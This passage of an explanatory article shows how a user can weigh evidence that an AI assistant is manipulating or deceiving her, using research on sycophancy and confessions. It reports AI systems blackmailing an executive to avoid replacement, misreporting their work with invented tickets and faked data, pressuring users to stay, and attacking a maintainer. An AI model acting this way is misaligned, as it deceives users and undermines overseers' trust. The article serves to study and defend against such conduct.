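| Urgency | "You have ten minutes to stop this." | The bank can't recall the money after that |
| Scarcity | "Only one fraud specialist is free today." | Only one is free |
| Threat | "If this goes out, you may miss payroll." | The payment is that large |
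| Guilt | "Your colleagues trusted you with this account." | Rarely, because it tells her nothing about the payment |
| Flattery | "You spot fraud better than the bank does." | Rarely, but a sycophantic one might say it at any time |
| False authority | "The bank's security team has confirmed it." | The bank has confirmed it, so the authority is real |

Four of the six could be plain information. Guilt and flattery have less to do with the payment, so an honest assistant has less reason to use them. Flattery was associated with greater persuasion in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, but it isn't a reliable sign of a lie because many models routinely flatter people.

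PUPPET does not count a tactic alone as manipulation. Shen and colleagues also ask whether the AI hides its aim, whether it exploits a weakness and whether it tailors its approach to the person. They treat whether the influence is wrong as a separate question. In their experiment, some of the AIs that used these tactics had a hidden aim that was meant to benefit the participant.

Like the researchers who labelled the DISARM replies, two trained raters in this experiment often disagreed about which tactic the AI was using. They chose the same label for only 55 per cent of 98 replies. They agreed more often about the AI's aim, giving identical scores in 13 of 17 conversations for how strongly it had pursued its hidden incentive. The sample is small, but it suggests the treasurer may do better to ask what the assistant is pushing her towards than to work out which tactic it is using. One person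 who tried an early version of DISARM told Smith and colleagues they felt the AI "was trying to push me, but I didn't know how".

### How much should urgency count?

Suppose that 80 per cent of manipulative messages are urgent. In ordinary matters, such as choosing new accounting software, perhaps only 5 per cent of honest messages are. The likelihood ratio of an urgent message is then 80 divided by 5, or 16. In an emergency, perhaps 40 per cent of honest messages are urgent, and the ratio falls to 2. All these percentages are illustrative. If the treasurer puts the chance of manipulation at 5 per cent, as she did for deception, an urgent message changes it as follows:

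ordinary matter: 1/19 × 16 = 16/19, or a probability of about 46 per cent

emergency: 1/19 × 2 = 2/19, or a probability of about 10 per cent

The same words should therefore make her very suspicious in one setting and only slightly more suspicious in the other. Her case is closer to the emergency, because speed matters when someone is about to pay a fraudster. If the software company puts "act within ten minutes" on every fraud alert, the ratio is 1 and the deadline is not evidence either way about the assistant's honesty.

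But she can't conclude that there is an emergency just because the assistant told her so. An assistant that invents a fraud also invents the emergency that would make its urgency seem normal. She needs to check facts that don't depend on the assistant, such as whether a payment is waiting to go out and how long her bank usually takes to release one.

With the same figures, a calm message would lower her estimate to about 1 per cent in an ordinary matter and a little under 2 per cent in an emergency. But that depends on the guess that manipulators usually sound urgent, and experiments with AI advisers suggest they often don't.

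### Do the tactics add anything to a hidden objective?

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to make hypothetical decisions with an AI's help. Some chose between products, and others chose how to handle an emotional problem such as a conflict. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product that didn't exist or self-blame. Participants rated the options before and after talking to the AI.

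The researchers compared three advisers. The first was neutral and tried to help. The second had a hidden objective to steer the participant towards a harmful option, and the third had the same kind of objective plus a list of established psychological tactics. The table shows how often people switched to a harmful option, and how many of those making purchases mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked.

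| Adviser | Harmful switch, purchases | Harmful switch, emotional problems | Mentioned a motive, purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% | 0% |
| Hidden objective | 61.4% | 42.3% | 13.2% |
| Hidden objective and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% | 28.9% |

The hidden objective had a large effect, and adding the list of tactics had no measurable further effect. (The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, 35.8 per cent for the neutral adviser and 62.3 per cent for the one with only a hidden objective.) The hidden objective also made advisers less likely to move people to the best option. In the purchasing decisions, the neutral adviser did so in 31.7 per cent of cases, while each of the manipulative advisers did so in about 5 per cent.

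The tactics seem to have made the adviser easier to suspect without making it more effective. Even so, most people who received them didn't mention noticing anything, and 79 per cent of those making purchases described the AI as helpful. Each group had only about 40 people, so the study could have missed a moderate increase in effectiveness. Measured by people's ratings of the options, the adviser's effect was somewhat larger with the tactics for purchases and somewhat smaller for emotional problems.

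The adviser without the list could also apply pressure on its own initiative. The experiment therefore shows that telling an AI to use tactics made little difference, but it doesn't show that the tactics are ineffective.

The adviser with the list rarely used the tactics people tend to associate with scams. Urgency appeared in 3.0 per cent of its replies about purchases and 0.3 per cent of those about emotional problems, and guilt appeared in 2.4 and 5.1 per cent respectively. It more often made people feel good, in 30 per cent of its replies about purchases and 46 per cent of those about emotional problems. If manipulative replies were urgent only 3 per cent of the time and honest ones 5 per cent, urgency would have a likelihood ratio of 0.6, making it slight evidence of honesty. Criminals who want an immediate bank transfer surely use urgency far more than this, but the treasurer shouldn't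 expect an AI with a hidden objective to sound like them.

### Does more pressure work better?

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study from Google DeepMind, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. One group talked to an AI that had a secret goal of moving them towards one side but was told not to deceive anyone or invent false information. Another group talked to an AI that had the same kind of goal and was told to use manipulative tactics. A control group read cards with one-sided arguments.

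The next table shows the share of people who switched sides among those who started on the opposite side from the AI or the cards. The percentages come from the paper's counts and odds ratios.

| Topic | One-sided cards | AI with a secret goal | AI with a secret goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |

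People also acted on what they came to believe. They could keep a small bonus or stake it on the investment strategy they had chosen. About 60 per cent of those who had talked to either AI staked some of it, compared with 52 per cent of those who had read the cards.

The researchers counted eight kinds of manipulative cue, including guilt, fear and false urgency, in the conversations about public policy. At least one appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies from the AI instructed to use tactics and in 8.8 per cent of replies from the AI given only a secret goal. Yet the difference between 49 and 46 per cent in the first row is not statistically significant, nor are the differences on the other three public policy outcomes.

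However, the AI told to use explicit tactics did significantly better than the other AI on three of the 12 outcomes that the researchers compared across all three topics. Two of those outcomes concerned health. This may be partly because the other AI was dull when it discussed health. Participants rated it as less knowledgeable and more repetitive than the AIs that discussed policy or investments, and it persuaded people no better than the cards.

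People changed their beliefs less in conversations where the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it blamed an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons. The AI may have used guilt and fear mainly in response to people who were already resisting. Still, the pattern gives the treasurer reason to pay attention if the assistant starts telling her, even calmly, that the bank or her colleague can't be trusted.

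On health and public policy, Indian participants were less likely than British or American participants to become more convinced of a view they already leaned towards, but more likely to put money behind their choice. Counting how many people change their minds may therefore miss some of an AI's influence on what they do.

Shen and colleagues also found that detecting manipulative tactics hardly predicted how far a person's belief moved. They applied several existing detection methods to conversations between GPT-4o and 1,035 people. The only score that helped was a general rating of persuasiveness, and its correlation with the change in belief was just 0.14. The detectors may be poor, since GPT-4o also did the scoring, but a person who watches for tactics could make the same errors.

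### Pressure as evidence of a hidden objective

Google DeepMind's study also provides data for a rough estimate of a real likelihood ratio. To get more conversations about public policy, Akbulut and colleagues had a language model play the participant, and they added an adviser that only tried to help. Manipulative cues appeared in 1.9 per cent of the helpful adviser's replies, 22.3 per cent of replies from the adviser with a secret goal, and 64.5 per cent of replies from the adviser that was also told to use manipulative tactics. A reply with such a cue was therefore about 12 times as likely to come from an adviser with only a secret goal as from a helpful one (22.3 divided by 1.9), which gives a likelihood ratio of about 12. If the treasurer started with a 5 per cent chance that the assistant had a secret goal, one such reply would raise it to about 38 per cent.

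Pressure from the AI is evidence of a hidden objective, not of a lie. The adviser with only a secret goal applied pressure even though it was instructed not to deceive.

The ratio is probably much lower for fraud warnings, because even an honest one has to mention a danger, while honest advice on public policy seldom needs to frighten anyone. If a fifth of honest fraud warnings contained what looked like a manipulative cue, the ratio would be close to 1. The estimate also depends on the language model that did the counting. The model correctly judged 95 per cent of a set of clear examples, but only 57 per cent of a set chosen to include difficult ones, and a few mistakes are enough to change a figure as small as 1.9 per cent.

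A deeper difficulty with using an appeal to fear as evidence of lying is that the treasurer can't identify one without first knowing whether the danger is real, which is what she is trying to find out. Akbulut and colleagues define an appeal to fear as one that exaggerates a real danger or fabricates a new one. The treasurer can see that the warning about the payee is frightening, but not whether it is more frightening than the facts justify.

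A lack of pressure should reassure a user only a little. With real participants, the adviser with only a secret goal used a pressure cue in fewer than one reply in eleven. If the cues were spread evenly, about 63 per cent of its conversations would contain none in the first five replies.

### When companion chatbots don't want the user to leave

An AI can also pressure people for reasons that have little to do with any factual claim. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied how chatbots that offer friendship or romance respond when a user says goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies to a goodbye from each of six popular apps. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4 per cent of the replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5 per cent for Chai to 59 per cent for PolyBuzz. Although the paper's abstract calls these "real farewells",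 the apps were not replying to real users. GPT-4o wrote the earlier messages in each conversation, and the researchers supplied the goodbyes.

The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included claims that the chatbot would suffer if the user left, hints that it had something interesting to share, and role-play in which it grabbed the user by the arm. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellbeing app owned by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies. That fits the idea that the pressure comes from business models that profit from longer conversations, but one exception is weak evidence. The audit also can't show whether any company planned the replies or its model learned them in training.

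De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on 1,161 American adults, who talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes before saying goodbye. After a neutral reply, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds. They stayed for 42 seconds when the chatbot pleaded that it existed "solely" for them, and for 98 seconds when it told them it wanted to say one more thing before they went.

Curiosity explained much of why the "one more thing" message kept people talking, and anger led some people to reply to the more forceful messages. Many people were being polite. In about three-quarters of 250 conversations where people kept writing after a manipulative reply, they said again that they were leaving. Guilt didn't explain why people stayed, even when the message seemed designed to cause it, but they had used the chatbot for only 15 minutes, and guilt may matter more after months of daily conversation.

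The most effective tactic also provoked the least resistance. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges. They rated every manipulative reply as more manipulative than a neutral one, but the "one more thing" message did not make them any more inclined to stop using the app or warn others about it. The pleading and the grabbed arm made people want to do both. If the treasurer relies on her irritation to detect manipulation, she will notice clumsy pressure but miss the most effective kind.

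### Attacks, false identities and blackmail

AI agents can act on their own as well as answer questions, which gives them more ways to apply pressure. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the software library Matplotlib, described on his blog how an AI agent had published an article attacking him by name after he turned down its code. The article accused him of prejudice against AI contributors. In PUPPET's terms, this was a threat to his standing among his peers. The pressure was open, and Shambaugh could easily judge what the article got wrong about him, though strangers who read it could not.

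In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported on an agent that used fake identities to pressure another software maintainer, who refused. The pressure was itself deceptive, because the people who seemed to be applying it did not exist.

A threat can also be sincere. In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published simulations in which a model with access to a fictional company's email learned that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Models from several developers often threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the plan. Claude Opus 4 did so in 96 per cent of runs in one version of the test. Within the story the affair was real and the model had the means to expose it, so the executive would have been wrong to conclude from the pressure that the threat was a bluff.

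These simulations are out of date as a guide to current models, and they gave the model few ways to avoid replacement other than blackmail. Anthropic has since reported that its newer models no longer resort to blackmail in this test. That is encouraging, although the models may recognise such a famous scenario as a test.

### Is the pressure meant to prevent checking?

Whether the assistant's claim is true is a separate question from whether its pressure is meant to stop the treasurer from checking. If the assistant earns a fee for every payment it stops, it might discourage her from calling the bank even when the fraud is real, because the bank could then stop the payment first. If it has misread an old file, its claim is false, but it might not discourage her from calling.

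Pressure against checking is much more informative than urgency alone, because an honest assistant usually gains from a check that would prove it right. Suppose that among urgent fraud warnings, 30 per cent of the manipulative ones discourage every outside check, while only 2 per cent of the honest ones do. These figures are invented as well. The likelihood ratio is 15, and the treasurer can multiply it by the ratio of 2 for urgency in an emergency because the new rates apply only to messages that are already urgent:

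1/19 × 2 × 15 = 30/19, or a probability of about 61 per cent

If the assistant does not object to a check, the ratio is 70 divided by 98, or about 0.7, and the chance of manipulation falls from 10 per cent to about 7.

She has to look at exactly which checks the assistant discourages. An honest assistant may well tell her not to call the number in the supplier's latest email, because a fraudster could answer it. She could still check in other ways, such as by calling the number in the signed contract. It would be more worrying if the assistant rejected every way of checking, or insisted that she use only a number it had supplied. An assistant can also prevent a check without mentioning one, by setting a deadline too short for a phone call. If the deadline is real, though, the lack of time is not a tactic.

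If the treasurer objected to the pressure and the AI replied more calmly, she would still learn little about whether it was lying. Smith and colleagues instructed their manipulative AI to back off whenever a participant resisted, and it kept its hidden objective when it backed off.

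## What is learned by confronting the AI?

The treasurer could ask the assistant whether it is lying to her, but people rarely do this. In the DISARM experiment, participants directly confronted their manipulative AI in fewer than 5 per cent of turns. Asking would take only a few seconds of her ten minutes, but an honest assistant and a deceptive one may well give the same answer.

### What an assurance is worth

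Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that are free to send and don't commit the sender to anything. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when an adviser knows something the listener doesn't, how much such messages can convey depends on how closely their interests agree. If they want exactly the same outcome, the adviser can reveal everything and the listener can believe it. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare explains that when one side's gain is always the other's loss, the listener does no better than if the adviser had said nothing.

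Most advisers fall somewhere in between. Suppose that anywhere from 0 to 100 of this month's invoices need checking by hand, that every number is equally likely, and that only the assistant has the right number. The treasurer wants to check exactly that many. The assistant's operator earns a fee for each check, so the assistant aims to have her check 10 more than necessary. It would add 10 if she believed whatever number it gave, and 20 if she learned to subtract 10, so she can't rely on any exact number.

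She can still learn something from a vague message. Suppose the assistant tells her only "few", meaning fewer than 30, or "many", meaning more. Her best guess is 15 if she hears "few" and 65 if she hears "many". When the right number is exactly 30, the operator would like her to check 40, which is equally far from both guesses:

40 − 15 = 65 − 40 = 25

Below 30 the operator prefers the result of "few", and above 30 it prefers the result of "many", so the assistant gains nothing by using the wrong word. This assumes that each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its preferred number. If the operator wanted 25 or more extra checks, she would learn nothing from the assistant's choice of word.

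An assistant's assurance that "I am being honest with you" is less informative than an answer of "few" or "many", because the assistant has the same reason to give it whatever the facts are. If honest assistants gave this assurance 99 per cent of the time and deceptive ones 97 per cent, the treasurer's estimate of the chance that the assistant is deceptive would fall from 5 per cent to 4.9.

Aumann and Hart (2003), in *Long Cheap Talk*, prove that a long conversation can still achieve more than a single message, even when one side is strictly better informed. A language model may also respond to a request for honesty in a way that a calculating adviser would not. In 2025, Anthropic tested ways to make dishonest models honest, and prompts that encourage honesty were among the most effective. Asking for the truth may therefore help, but the treasurer can't tell from the reply whether it worked.

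### What happens when she insists

If the treasurer tells the assistant that its assurance is wrong, the assistant may change its answer. She could easily take this as proof that the first answer was false. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, a 2026 paper, distinguishes two kinds of change: abandoning a correct answer when the user has offered no new information, and correcting a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence. An accusation contains no evidence about the payment, so a change that follows it is often of the first kind.

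In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two small models from the Qwen and Llama families switched from a right answer to a wrong one under pressure 42 and 43 per cent of the time. The same pressure moved them from a wrong answer to the right one only 12.5 and 14 per cent of the time. If the Qwen model had answered 80 out of 100 questions correctly and a user challenged every answer, it would give up about 33 correct answers and gain two or three, leaving at most 49 right. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports a similar imbalance for short factual questions, where empty challenges led models to abandon correct answers but not to correct wrong ones.

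Other models change their answers less often when challenged. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11 per cent of answers, while making a false counter-claim changed 15 to 34 per cent. The treasurer would therefore do more damage by insisting that the payment is genuine than by asking the assistant to think again.

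The largest of these studies, *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026), warns against summing up a model's firmness in one number. It ran about 760,000 tests on eleven frontier models. The study compared each challenge with an identical conversation without the challenge, because models sometimes change their answers anyway. How easily a model gave way to a bare challenge barely predicted how easily it gave way to someone who asserted the opposite. One model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without any written work. If the assistant changes its mind, the treasurer should look for new reasoning that she can check.

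Huang and Zhang also found that pressure pushed models towards "no" on yes-or-no questions. They did not ask models about their own honesty, but if pressure has the same effect there, a model's answer could depend on how the question is worded. "No" is a confession if a user asks "Were you honest with me?" but a denial if the user asks "Were you lying to me?"

Models can be too slow to change an answer as well as too quick. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They then told it the answer and accuracy of a second, fictitious model, both of which they had chosen.

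When another model disagreed, Gemma changed its answer 39 per cent of the time if it could see its original answer and 85 per cent of the time if it could not. With the original answer hidden, disagreement moved Gemma's confidence about 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule would justify, while agreement moved it about 1.1 times as far. Even when Gemma was told that the other model was right only half the time, no better than a coin toss, it usually switched unless it had been at least 77 per cent confident.

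In an ordinary chat, the assistant can see what it has already told the treasurer, so two opposing biases may affect its answer to a challenge. One favours its earlier words and the other favours whoever contradicts them, and neither has much to do with whether it was lying. However, Gemma was responding to neutral advice from a machine, and an angry user may have a different effect.

### What a confession is worth

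These experiments concern answers to factual questions, but a model that gives up a correct answer under pressure may also admit to a lie it never told. Suppose that an assistant that is deceiving the treasurer confesses 60 per cent of the time when she accuses it, and one that isn't confesses 50 per cent of the time. These rates are invented. The likelihood ratio of a confession is 60 divided by 50, or 1.2:

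1/19 × 1.2 = 1.2/19, or a probability of about 6 per cent

If the assistant denies lying, the ratio is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8, and her estimate falls to about 4 per cent. She learns about as much as she would by judging its tone.

The ratio could even be below 1. An operator that orders an assistant to lie may also order it to deny lying, while an honest assistant, under no such order, may agree with whatever the treasurer alleges. In that case a confession would be slight evidence of honesty. Training can make confessions more useful. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* describes OpenAI's attempt, but the resulting model falsely admitted to hallucinating in 11 per cent of test cases.

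Research on humans suggests that the treasurer will believe a confession more readily than she should. Levine, Kim and Blair (2010), in *(In)accuracy at Detecting True and False Confessions and Denials*, had people judge interviews in which someone confessed to cheating or denied it. They tended to believe confessions, true or false, and doubted denials more. The researchers attribute this to people looking for a motive to lie, since an innocent person seems to have no motive to confess.

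Experience doesn't seem to help people tell true confessions from false ones. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) played students and police investigators ten confessions by prison inmates, half of them invented for the study. The police were more confident than the students but less accurate. Kassin also reports that confessions were part of the evidence in 15 to 25 per cent of a group of convictions later found to be wrongful.

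Human confessions seem convincing because an innocent person who confesses risks prison. An AI risks nothing by confessing, and its training may have rewarded it for agreeing with people, so its confession should count as weaker evidence than a human's.

### Two users who asked ChatGPT for the truth

Eugene Torres, an accountant in Manhattan, used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice. In May 2025 he asked it about the theory that reality is a simulation, according to a New York Times article reprinted in The Star as *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025). ChatGPT told him he was one of the "Breakers", souls placed in false systems to wake others. According to *Spiraling with ChatGPT* (Ha, 2025), it also encouraged him to stop taking his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine and cut off his friends and family, and he did all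 of this.

When Torres became suspicious, ChatGPT replied, "I lied. I manipulated. I wrapped control in poetry." It also told him that it had broken 12 other people the same way and that he should alert journalists, according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Tells Users to Alert the Media*.

The conversation is good evidence that ChatGPT gave Torres false and dangerous advice, but ChatGPT's confession is not good evidence that it had planned to do so. ChatGPT doesn't ordinarily have access to strangers' conversations, so its claim about 12 other victims had no obvious source. It had already spent days telling Torres that he was trapped in a false world, and a secret plot against him was a natural continuation of that story. Torres had reason to stop trusting what ChatGPT told him, including the confession.

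Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner, got reassurance instead. Over 21 days and 300 hours of conversation, ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a powerful mathematical formula and that much of the world's technology was in danger. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time ChatGPT told him it was all real, according to DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, another reprint from the New York Times. Under Bayes' rule, these assurances should have counted for little more than one, because they all came from the same source in the same conversation.

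ChatGPT also told Brooks that it had reported their conversation to OpenAI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, read the whole transcript and found that this was false (Fortune, 2025). ChatGPT could not start a review of the conversation. Adler could check the claim against what the system was able to do, rather than rely on the chatbot's account of itself.

Brooks escaped the delusion after he described his discovery to another chatbot, Google's Gemini. Gemini received the whole implausible story at once, while ChatGPT had built it up over many messages. Gemini was not necessarily the more sensible model, because when the New York Times gave parts of the original conversation to Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, both continued it much as ChatGPT had. According to Longreads (2025), Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour, told the newspaper that chatbots can struggle to recognise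 that a long conversation has become absurd. A second model can therefore be useful mainly because it hasn't taken part in the conversation.

A chatbot can also respond to doubt by elaborating on a false story. When a Californian user named Small doubted ChatGPT's claims about her past lives, it told her she was 42,000 years old and supplied more detail, according to OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026). She told the reporter that the repetition made the story feel more plausible.

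These cases are too few to show how most chatbots react, and newer models may do better or worse. In 2026, researchers in New York and London tested five models on a simulated user with delusions, and 404 Media reports that the risk differed between models.

### Excuses and invented motives

An AI can also respond to a challenge with an excuse. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, published by the research organisation Transluce in April 2025, describes a conversation in which a user asked an early version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, for a large random prime number. The model gave a number that it claimed to have found by running a program, although it had no tool for running programs. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, the model blamed a copying mistake, then claimed that it could no longer recover the original number.

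Each excuse would have been reasonable from a human programmer, which may be why the model produced it. Transluce also suggested that o3 may have had no record of how it reached its earlier answers, because the system discarded its private reasoning after each turn. If so, the model no longer had the information needed to answer a question such as "How did you get this?" It is well established that the excuses were false, since anyone can test whether a number is prime and the researchers knew which tools the model had, but it is much less clear whether the model was trying to deceive anyone.

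The incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected from X include confessions as well as excuses. A coding agent called CofounderGPT repeatedly told its user that it had fixed a fault in a dashboard, then invented data to make the repair look real. It explained that it had been hurrying "so you'd stop being angry", as quoted by Common Dreams. This explanation would be plausible even if the agent had invented it, as it did the data, because the user was angry and an agent might well learn to calm angry people down.

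Another user spent months suggesting edits to Grokipedia, the online encyclopaedia run by Elon Musk's company xAI, through xAI's chatbot Grok. Grok described queues of edits awaiting human review, gave ticket numbers and promised answers within 48 to 72 hours. When confronted, it said that none of this was real. In a post, the user treated this admission as proof, although it came from the same chatbot that had given the ticket numbers. The admission is probably true, because chatbots often invent this kind of detail, but xAI's records would be much better evidence.

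The table shows what users could have checked in five of these incidents. The evidence is only what users posted.

| AI | What it told the user | What the user could check |
|---|---|---|
| CofounderGPT | It had fixed the dashboard | Whether the dashboard worked |
| Grok | People were reviewing the edits | Whether xAI had any record of them |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | It had saved some files, confirmed twice when asked | Whether the files were on the disk |
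| Unnamed agent | It would stop inventing alerts about popular posts | Whether the posts in later alerts existed |
| Unnamed agent | It had recommended a design to keep itself in control | Whether the design had technical advantages, but not the motive |

The third and fourth incidents show why a direct answer is not enough. Claude's user lost the data despite asking twice, and the agent that promised to stop inventing alerts went on doing it. In the fifth, the AI confessed to a desire for control, which is much more alarming, but a sycophantic model might confess to that motive just because the user suggested it.

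### Questions that produce evidence

The treasurer will learn most from questions whose answers she can check without the assistant. If she asks "Are you lying?" or "Why did you do that?", she has only the assistant's word to go on. But if she asks for the reference number of the bank message that flagged the payee, she can look for that message on the bank's website.

Suppose she finds the message in 80 per cent of cases when the assistant is not deceiving her, and in 10 per cent when it is. In the other 20 per cent of cases without deception, the assistant has made an honest mistake. These figures are illustrative:

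message found: 1/19 × 10/80 = 1/152, or a probability of about 0.7 per cent

message not found: 1/19 × 90/20 = 4.5/19, or a probability of about 19 per cent

Either result changes her estimate much more than a confession or a denial would. The message could still mislead her if the assistant has left out something important, such as the supplier's letter about its new account. So she could also ask what evidence it has that the payment is genuine, and look at the supplier's file herself.

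A refusal to answer can be informative too. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with situations in which people can withhold information but can't lie about it, because others can verify it. If an honest assistant could easily name the bank's message, a refusal to name it gives her a reason for suspicion. But the refusal isn't informative if the software doesn't let the assistant see the bank's messages.

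She should ask these questions before she accuses the assistant, since it may change its answers afterwards. She should also avoid suggesting the answer. "What did you check, and where can I see it?" is better than "You did check with the bank, didn't you?", because a sycophantic assistant can just answer yes to the second. A detailed reply isn't enough to show that it checked, either. Grok's ticket numbers looked just like real ones, and the way to check them was to ask xAI.

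## Which checks can the person make?

The treasurer can check the assistant's warning in five ways, listed here from strongest to weakest. She can confirm it through a source the assistant did not choose, ask for a prediction she can soon test, ask again in a fresh session with the framing reversed, ask a second model, or consider who gains if she follows the advice. No experiment seems to have compared all five, so this ranking is based on how easily a deceptive assistant could influence the result and how much she learns about the payment itself.

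### A source the AI did not choose

The treasurer can call the supplier at the phone number in the signed contract and ask which account it uses. Because the supplier knows its own account, the treasurer will be able to catch a wrong one whether it came from a lie, an honest mistake or a sycophantic guess.

Suppose she thinks fraud is as likely as not, which is odds of 1 to 1. If a fraudster changed the bank details, the supplier will deny the change in 99 per cent of calls. If the change is genuine, a badly informed clerk will still deny it in 2 per cent. These figures are invented:

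change denied: 1/1 × 99/2 = 49.5, or a probability of fraud of about 98 per cent

change confirmed: 1/1 × 1/98 = 1/98, or about 1 per cent

She may still not know whether the assistant has a hidden objective, but she can now decide about this payment without knowing.

The check fails if she asks someone who doesn't have the answer. Her bank can tell her whether it flagged the payee this morning, but it may not know whether the supplier has opened a new account. A source can also seem independent when it isn't. For example, the supplier's file will match the assistant's claim if the assistant wrote the latest note in it.

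Searching the web is a weaker version of this check, because a website that repeats a claim is much weaker evidence than a person who has the original record. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot whose first answers were right half the time. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened. People who visited a greater number of ordinary websites were no more accurate. This may be because the researchers took the chatbot's wrong answers from common but misleading search results, so a search could lead people back to the same mistake. *The Decision to Verify* also cites five earlier experiments in which searching online made people 18 to 22 per cent more likely to rate false or misleading news as true.

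### A prediction that can soon be tested

The treasurer can ask the assistant what she will find in the next few minutes if the payment is fraudulent, and write down the answer before she looks. The most useful predictions would probably fail if the warning were false. For example, the assistant might predict that the name on the new account won't match the supplier's, which her bank may be able to check. If the names don't match in 90 per cent of frauds and 5 per cent of genuine changes, a correct prediction has a likelihood ratio of 18 in favour of fraud. If the assistant predicts only that somebody will email her about the payment this week, the figures might be 90 and 80 per cent, and she would learn almost nothing from a correct prediction.

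A prediction also lets her find out whether the assistant was right. Without that feedback, people learn very little from an adviser's record. But she has to make sure that the assistant can't produce the result itself. If it predicts that a red alert will appear on her dashboard at 3.05, the assistant may be the program that puts the alert there.

A correct prediction doesn't prove that the assistant is honest in general, since a strategic liar would also predict correctly until it had more to gain from lying. And many predictions take too long to test. Someone who asks a chatbot which pension fund to join may need 20 years to find out whether it was right. In the meantime, he can ask the chatbot what the fund charges each year and compare the answer with the fund's documents.

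### The same question in a fresh session

A fresh session is a new conversation in which the model can't see the old one. Some chatbots carry memories between conversations, so the user may need to turn this feature off. The treasurer can describe the payment in two fresh sessions, saying in one that it looks genuine to her and in the other that it looks fraudulent, and ask each time for a verdict with reasons. If the verdict follows her stated opinion, the model is probably just agreeing with her, and neither verdict is good evidence about the payment. If the model calls the payment suspicious both times and points to the same detail, sycophancy probably doesn't explain its answers. A fresh session can also reveal errors that have built up over a long conversation, as they did for Allan Brooks.

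The main weakness is that every session in the payment software may start with the same private instructions from the operator. Suppose a sound warning and a lie ordered by the operator each survive the change of framing 90 per cent of the time, and a sycophantic warning 20 per cent. If the warning survives, sycophancy becomes much less likely, but the treasurer has learned nothing about whether it is sound or an ordered lie. She could avoid the operator's instructions by using the same model in its developer's own app, if she can find out which model it is. This wouldn't help against an attacker if the new session read the same malicious email.

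### A second model

A model from another company is unlikely to have the same operator or private instructions. The treasurer should give it the facts of the payment, without the account numbers. The treasurer should also leave out the first assistant's argument, because the second model may otherwise build on it.

She should also ask for a second opinion before she has made up her mind. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025), in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, showed people 20 clips from the game show *Golden Balls*, in which contestants promise to share a prize and then secretly choose whether to share it or steal it. An algorithm flagged four clips as very likely to end one way or the other. People relied on the flags much more if they saw them before the clip than after it, and only the early flags significantly improved their accuracy. The researchers think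 that people look for evidence to support whatever they heard first. If so, a late second opinion may have too little influence, but an early one could do more harm if it is wrong.

Two models can also make the same mistake. They learn from much of the same text, so a falsehood common online can end up in both. Researchers call this correlated error. Suppose two models each answer 10 per cent of yes-or-no questions wrongly. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 1 per cent of the time and both are right 81 per cent, so an answer they agree on is wrong in about 1 case in 80. But if the second model is wrong on half the questions the first one gets wrong, both are wrong 5 per cent of the time and both are right 85 per cent, so an answer they agree on is wrong in 1 case in 18.

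*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that the errors move together perfectly. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters. If n equally accurate forecasters have errors with a correlation of r, their average is as good as that of this many independent forecasters:

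n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For the three models this gives 3/2.54, or about 1.2. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 would be worth about 2.1.

Asking more models doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but the vote often failed to select that answer. Using better models may not solve the problem either, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more similar errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99 per cent of the questions that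 both got wrong.

The results from Yazan and colleagues fit this pattern. People who consulted another AI were more accurate overall and when the chatbot was right, but not clearly more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. Participants chose whether to consult another AI, so the experiment can't show that doing so caused the difference.
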